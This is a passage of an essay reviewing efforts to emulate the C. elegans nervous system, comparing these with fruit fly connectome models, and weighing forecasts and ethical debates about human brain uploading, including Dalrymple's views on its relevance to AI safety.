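Here τ is the delay. For many pairs of neurons, the kernel varied between trials and between animals, and some responses changed sign. A pair would have the same kernel every time if synapses had fixed weights and the rest of the network did not change. Likely causes of the variation include the worm's internal state, its recent history and individual differences in wiring, but the experiment did not separate them. Chemistry can also reverse the expected sign of a connection. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through one transmitter, but excites it overall because it also releases a peptide.

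slugbait93's worry about averaging looks less serious here. Kernels from the same pair resembled one another more than they resembled kernels from other pairs. A simulation built from the measured kernels also predicted which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm, and did so better than the models based on anatomy. Data pooled from many worms therefore kept a good deal of useful information, though matching these correlations is a much easier test than reproducing a worm's behaviour.

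The atlas has limits as a basis for emulation. It covers only the head, and it comes from worms that were far less active than normal. Off the microscope, the engineered strain crawled at 0.02–0.03 mm a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Activating one neuron at a time also cannot reveal effects that occur only when two inputs are combined.

Some dispute remains over how much the wiring could explain. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024) treats the discrepancy as only apparent. Its model allows synaptic weights only where the connectome has connections, and fits them to recordings made during stimulation. Because the approach needs these recordings, its success would not show that anatomy alone is enough to emulate the worm.

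### Why wiring seems to predict more in the fly

gwern also pointed to models of the fruit fly brain that predicted some responses mainly from wiring. In the best known, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by a single constant, which, according to Mineault, they found by trial and error. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

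Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to a network of 172,433 neurons covering the brain and the nerve cord. They kept Shiu's values and put the network in a simulated body. Fixed rules turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and motor neuron activity into leg movements. Across nine arenas, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources. It reached only 18% when they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs. The digital sphinx cannot explain this difference, because nothing in the network had learned to walk and the same rules applied to both versions.

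The 95% figure makes the fly results look more complete than they are. Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, and only seven passed in full. One escape signal failed to reach its motor neuron until they added an electrical synapse by hand, because the connectome records only chemical synapses. An odour activated 68% of the neurons in a brain region that handles smell memories, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. To get a realistic figure, they had to cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

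The contrast between the fly and the worm comes partly from how each was tested. Fly modellers mostly chose pathways with a known function, whereas Randi's comparison covered every pair of neurons the group could measure. Some well-studied worm pathways also behave as the wiring suggests. For example, activating AVE excites its strongly connected partner AVA, and both neurons help the worm move backwards. One commenter on the 2021 post described a worm model from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that set its weights roughly by counting synapses, much as Shiu later did, and turned round when it bumped into walls.

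There are also biological reasons for a difference. The fly models use neurons that fire spikes, which suits flies better than worms because most worm neurons respond in a graded way. Peptides also have only a short distance to diffuse in a worm, and Randi and colleagues suggest that peptide signalling may be particularly well suited to such a small animal. So although a worm has far fewer neurons than a fly, its wiring may be a poorer guide to what each neuron does.

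### What data are still lacking

*Scientists are close to simulating a worm brain* (Toohey, 2025) confirms that Michael Skuhersky, the doctoral student Dalrymple named in 2021, wrote the Asterisk essay. He thinks emulating the worm is now within reach. In the essay he proposes recording calcium activity in thousands of worms, then using symbolic regression, a method that searches for formulas that fit the data, to find each neuron's electrical properties and the strength of each connection. He admits that his plan may not account for the shapes of neurons or for signalling outside synapses, and Randi's results make the latter a serious gap.

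Existing recordings fall well short of what such plans require. Researchers can record about half of the worm's neurons at once. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for about 17 hours in total. Haspel and colleagues wanted 250 hours, about 15 times as much, and they also wanted to stimulate neurons. Calcium indicators are also too slow to capture fast changes in a neuron. Voltage sensors are faster, but their signals are weak, and voltage changes in worm neurons are often small.

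The anatomical data are also incomplete, because existing connectomes often miss some of the worm's gap junctions, the electrical synapses that join neurons directly. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests making one connectome detailed enough to find them all reliably, and mapping 100 worms to learn how much individuals differ. It also calls for recording each worm's neural activity and behaviour before mapping its wiring, since combining data from different worms makes it hard to learn how structure produces function.

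Current models reflect these gaps. BAAIWorm has detailed models of 136 neurons and a simulated body, and it zigzags towards food. Its makers set the synaptic properties by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity. That makes it better grounded than the Hiroshima worm, which was fitted only to behaviour, but different values might fit the recordings equally well. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only the neurons that help choose between forward and backward movement. It stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time, as Randi did in real worms, so the results can be compared directly with the atlas. As late as September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as "unresolved".

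All of these are generic models. To pass the test with differently trained worms, researchers would need a full set of measurements from one animal, which is much harder to collect than a pooled set. Activating each of the 188 head neurons once, at one stimulation every 30 seconds, would take 94 minutes, more than twice as long as Randi's longest recordings. Ten repetitions would take over 15 hours, and by then the worm would normally have forgotten what it had learned.

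## What the stall implies for human emulation, and whether faster progress is wanted

Kaufman reviewed worm research in 2011 to estimate when anyone might upload a person. His first answer, on LessWrong, was "probably hundreds of years". After other users objected, he changed it to "I don't think we'll be uploading anyone in this century". He defended that forecast in the comments on niconiconi's 2021 post, against the deleted commenter who had compared the worm to landing a rocket. Other users there disagreed about whether anyone should want human uploads.

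### Kaufman's extrapolation

In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Kaufman counted about 15 years of attempts to simulate the worm and expected success to take ten more. He guessed that a person would require about 100 times as much discovery and innovation, and that early successes would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold:

100 × (15 + 10) / 10 = 250 years

On LessWrong he had counted from the 1986 connectome instead, which gave 350 years. "Not this century" is much more cautious than either figure, since it would hold even if the 250-year estimate were nearly three times too long. But both multipliers were guesses, and Kaufman admitted to "huge uncertainties". If emulating a person took only 20 times as much work as emulating a worm, the estimate would be 50 years.

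The sum also adds ten years to the human estimate for each extra year the worm takes, even if nobody worked on the worm that year. If Dalrymple was right that people did very little from 2014 through 2017, those four years would add 40 years to the estimate. Kaufman also excluded advances in computing and scanning from his factor of 100, because they were already moving quickly. Yet much of the worm's delay came from waiting for better ways to measure living neurons, so he was partly multiplying a kind of delay he had meant to exclude.

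The deleted commenter similarly objected that nobody could extrapolate from neuroscientists' pace, because they still had poor tools and only enough money for small teams. Someone who learned in 1930 that nobody had sequenced a single gene might have made the same mistake about the human genome. Kaufman rejected the rocket comparison, replying that using worms to forecast human uploads was more like using progress in landing rockets to forecast a self-sustaining colony on Mars.

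The commenter then asked whether Kaufman would still put human emulation 58 years away, in 2100, if somebody demonstrated convincing emulated worms in 2042. Kaufman took such a demonstration to mean passing his test with trained worms, and said he would still expect at least 58 years. A worm upload that arrived more than 40 years after the first attempts would make him more pessimistic about human emulation.

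That is reasonable if people spend those 40 years trying hard. But if the delay comes mostly from a lack of money and researchers, it reflects how little anyone wanted an uploaded worm and is poor evidence of how long a well-funded human project would take.

### Four conditions for a new technology

The commenter proposed another way to judge when a technology will arrive, by asking whether it meets four conditions. The table gives the commenter's answers for worms and humans.

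| Condition | Uploading a worm | Uploading a human |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories have shown that it is feasible | No, because the optical tools are still prototypes | Not yet, but suppose that somebody has uploaded a tiny piece of human brain tissue |
| It is worth more than it costs | No, because it would bring little gain and probably cost tens of millions of dollars | Yes, because customers would give up everything they own, and uploads might have superhuman abilities |
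| Governments will not hold it back | Governments have no interest in worms | Governments would have to pursue it or lose their sovereignty |
| Each use encourages more, so that it spreads quickly | No, because one uploaded worm would not lead to others | Yes |

In the commenter's view, electric cars met these conditions once suitable lithium batteries existed in the 1990s. Jetpacks did not, because the rocket-powered ones of the 1960s flew for only 22 seconds and no design would save its user enough time to justify the cost of the fuel. The commenter conceded that the method cannot predict true breakthroughs such as the laser.

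The first "no" for the worm was already partly out of date, since Shipley had stimulated and recorded neurons in crawling worms by 2013. The second matters less than the commenter assumed, because public money pays for a lot of science that will never make a profit, and Randi and colleagues made their atlas without a market for uploaded worms.

The conditions give a good reason not to project the worm's slow pace onto human emulation. Investors who would never pay for a worm might pay a great deal for a chance to outlive their bodies, and the speed-up could then be much more than tenfold. Even a tenfold speed-up would cut Kaufman's 250 years to 25. But the commenter was supposing that somebody had already uploaded human brain tissue. Kaufman's forecast is largely about how long that would take, which the conditions do not help to estimate.

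### Steps and mazes

A commenter called Ben argued that physics allows both a computer big enough to emulate a brain and a scan of a dead brain's synapses. Ben expected progress to come in a sudden step rather than gradually, in which case a lack of visible progress would mean only that nobody had reached the step. Someone had made a similar point to Kaufman in 2011, citing the Human Genome Project, where most of the work seemed to go into developing methods and the sequencing then went quickly. Kaufman answered that even a finished worm emulation would represent only about 1% of the methods needed for a human.

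Charlie Sanders was more pessimistic, comparing forecasters to a traveller who sees a destination, measures the distance, adds a margin for delays and sets off, only to find a maze in between. Some paths are dead ends, and the traveller has to turn back. Sanders thought forecasts about brain scanning, self-driving cars and clean energy had all gone wrong in this way. orthonormal offered deep learning as a counterexample, because decades of work on neural networks had produced disappointing results before progress became very fast.

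Either a step or a maze would produce long periods with little to show, so we cannot tell from the stall which of them lies ahead. Deep learning shows that a stalled field can suddenly take off, but one success chosen in hindsight does not show how often this happens. Worm research has had some of both the step and the maze, since the atlas by Randi and colleagues was a sudden advance that also revealed a new difficulty, the signals outside synapses.

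### How much carries over from worms to humans

The arguments about money, steps and mazes apply to worms and humans alike. Whether a worm would teach anyone how to emulate a human depends on biology. Kaufman's reasons for doubt in 2011 were that worms are transparent and thin, have few inputs and outputs, learn little, and keep the same neural structure as they do so. (The results of Chandra and colleagues count against the last reason.)

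According to Asterisk, current optical methods can follow neural activity only about 0.75 mm into tissue, so they cannot record a whole human brain. Asterisk gives this as a reason to emulate the worm first. Researchers can measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn to predict activity from structure, and then apply what they learn to brains where they can measure only structure. Ed Boyden and colleagues describe a similar sequence in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), starting with the worm and moving on to the larval zebrafish, the mouse and possibly the human.

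Another commenter in 2011 expected human emulation to follow soon after worm emulation. If most of the difficulty lies in what happens inside each cell, then anyone who can emulate the worm's 302 neurons has solved most of the problem and is close to emulating larger brains. On this view, quick progress could follow a long stall. The worm's varied chemical signals give the argument some support, but a solution for worm neurons might not work for human ones.

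Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist working on brain scanning, went further and told Kaufman that a well-studied part of a mammal's brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate than the worm. He said researchers could already tell by appearance whether many retinal synapses were excitatory or inhibitory, but did not know this for the worm's synapses. Larson disagreed, saying that nobody had a connectome of the retina at the time, its cell types were still in dispute, and experiments on it cost far more. If Hayworth was right, the worm is a poor guide to how hard other brains are to emulate, because it is unusually hard for its size.

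Even a successful worm upload would not have settled the debate over human uploading. In 2012 Wei Dai asked whether one could scale up from a worm to get an upper limit on the computing power a human upload would need. Dalrymple thought so, to within a factor of 10 or 100, but expected sceptics to adapt their arguments. They could say that worm neurons do not fire spikes, or that he had not modelled learning. They could also have fairly objected to the difference in scale, since a single neuron in the human cortex can have 10,000 synapses, while the worm's entire nervous system has fewer than 8,000.

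*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that emulating animals with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. For humans, mapping the wiring alone would cost far more. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, that is a fall from about $1.4 quadrillion to $86 billion. Kaufman was therefore right that scanning would improve quickly whatever happened to the worm.

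### Whether faster progress is wanted

Josh Jacobson was surprised that niconiconi treated progress on emulation as so desirable, and thought that most LessWrong users would disagree. He wrote that the lack of progress "may be a quite good thing". Jacobson's comment surprised niconiconi in turn.

RomanS wanted emulation as a way to avoid death. A mind running as software could be backed up and spread over many computers, so no single accident would destroy it. RomanS accepted that uploading could raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but expected it to do more good than harm. J Thomas Moros hoped that emulation would revive cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were preserved at very low temperatures after death.

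Matt Goldenberg worried about vast suffering among emulated minds. The ability to copy a mind as a backup, which appeals to RomanS, would also let people make a million copies and mistreat them. The victims could not escape by dying unless somebody switched them off.

In his answer of 7 October 2021, Dalrymple gave Goldenberg's worry some support by arguing that a life of suffering needs fewer resources than a flourishing one. The same computing power could then run more miserable minds than happy ones, so people who cared only about saving resources, or who wanted to do harm, could create suffering on a larger scale than others could create happiness. This counts against assuming that more minds would mean more happiness, but it doesn't show that most emulated minds would suffer, because that also depends on who runs them and what the law allows.

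He also thought that the benefits of emulation would outweigh the risk of human extinction only under particular assumptions. The comparison requires weighing the people uploading might save against everyone who would be lost to extinction, including people not yet born, and judging whether emulation makes extinction more or less likely. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could want emulation eventually and still reject a small added risk of extinction.

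Finally, he held that none of this justifies haste. This was his real disagreement with RomanS, and it matters because people die while others wait. Moros's hope is more compatible with patience, because cryonics patients lose little by waiting another century if preservation works and someone keeps them cold.

RomanS replied that nothing is worse than permanent death, and considered one such death at least as bad as one person experiencing the worst possible suffering until the end of the universe. Another user was "baffled" by this and doubted that almost anyone would agree. The comparison is odd because the person who suffers until the end of the universe presumably dies then too, and so undergoes both. RomanS could answer that dying later is better, but that assumes extra years of extreme suffering are worth having. RomanS could also answer that a living person may still be rescued, but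 that changes the example. Even if the comparison is right, copying uploaded minds could create more suffering minds than uploading saves from death.

Both sides assumed that an emulation would be conscious. One commenter thought that human experience might be the brain's computation plus something else, in which case a perfect emulation could behave like a person and feel nothing. Another replied that engineers need not explain consciousness to reproduce it, and cited the philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so if experience faded, the person would still sincerely report vivid colours while hardly seeing any. Chalmers finds this implausible, though not impossible. If emulations did feel nothing, uploading would not save RomanS from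 death, and Goldenberg would not need to worry about their suffering.

### Dalrymple on emulation and AI safety

Dalrymple's views on AI changed after Nemaload. In 2012 he wrote that he was "just not worried about AI risk" and that he valued technological progress for its own sake, but he has since marked those comments as no longer endorsed.

In 2020 he confirmed that he had given the workshop talk about his failed attempt to emulate the worm. An attendee had thought he was glad that nobody had succeeded. He corrected this, saying that he wished more neuroscientists were trying to understand the worm's whole nervous system, although he now preferred work more directly related to AI safety. He thought that studying simple animals might help people interpret how AI systems make decisions, and that it would probably not make AI more capable until researchers understood something about as complex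 as a spider. But he doubted that the techniques would transfer, so he called worm research only "weakly good" for AI safety.

Dalrymple was less impressed by the more common argument that human uploads would make AI safer. He wrote that this argument would be irrelevant if people built artificial general intelligence from scratch by mid-century. By 2023 he had found a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with jacobjacob, Anders Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The plan appealed for AI safety because uploaded researchers could work faster than living ones and might be easier to trust than an AI trained on text.

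The plan relies on expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that light microscopes can see finer detail. Expanding a human brain 11-fold in each direction would give it a volume of about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope can scan about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years (about 3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take

1.9 / (10⁻¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁸) ≈ 600,000 microscopes

At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. Scanning with powerful X-rays might need only $3 billion of equipment, but it could not distinguish nearly as many kinds of protein. Dalrymple thought the proteins in neurons' membranes had to be measured, and he put the chance that they would be an obstacle at about 70%.

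jacobjacob's list of what he would start in his first week with a billion dollars included "Finish the C. elegans upload". A commenter thought the worm should come before any larger brain, because nobody yet knew which details an emulation could safely leave out. Dalrymple had argued that chemicals diffuse too slowly to account for quick thinking, but the commenter pointed out that worms store some of what they learn in proteins inside their neurons, over hours. If an uploaded worm passed Kaufman's test, that would show the scan had captured enough for at least one kind of memory.

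Dalrymple expected that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Critics in the discussion thought such uploads would be of little use as researchers, since difficult research means building on new ideas for weeks or months. Dalrymple was unsure about that, but he doubted that even uploads able to learn would save the world. He gave that doubt as part of the reason he was no longer pursuing uploading.
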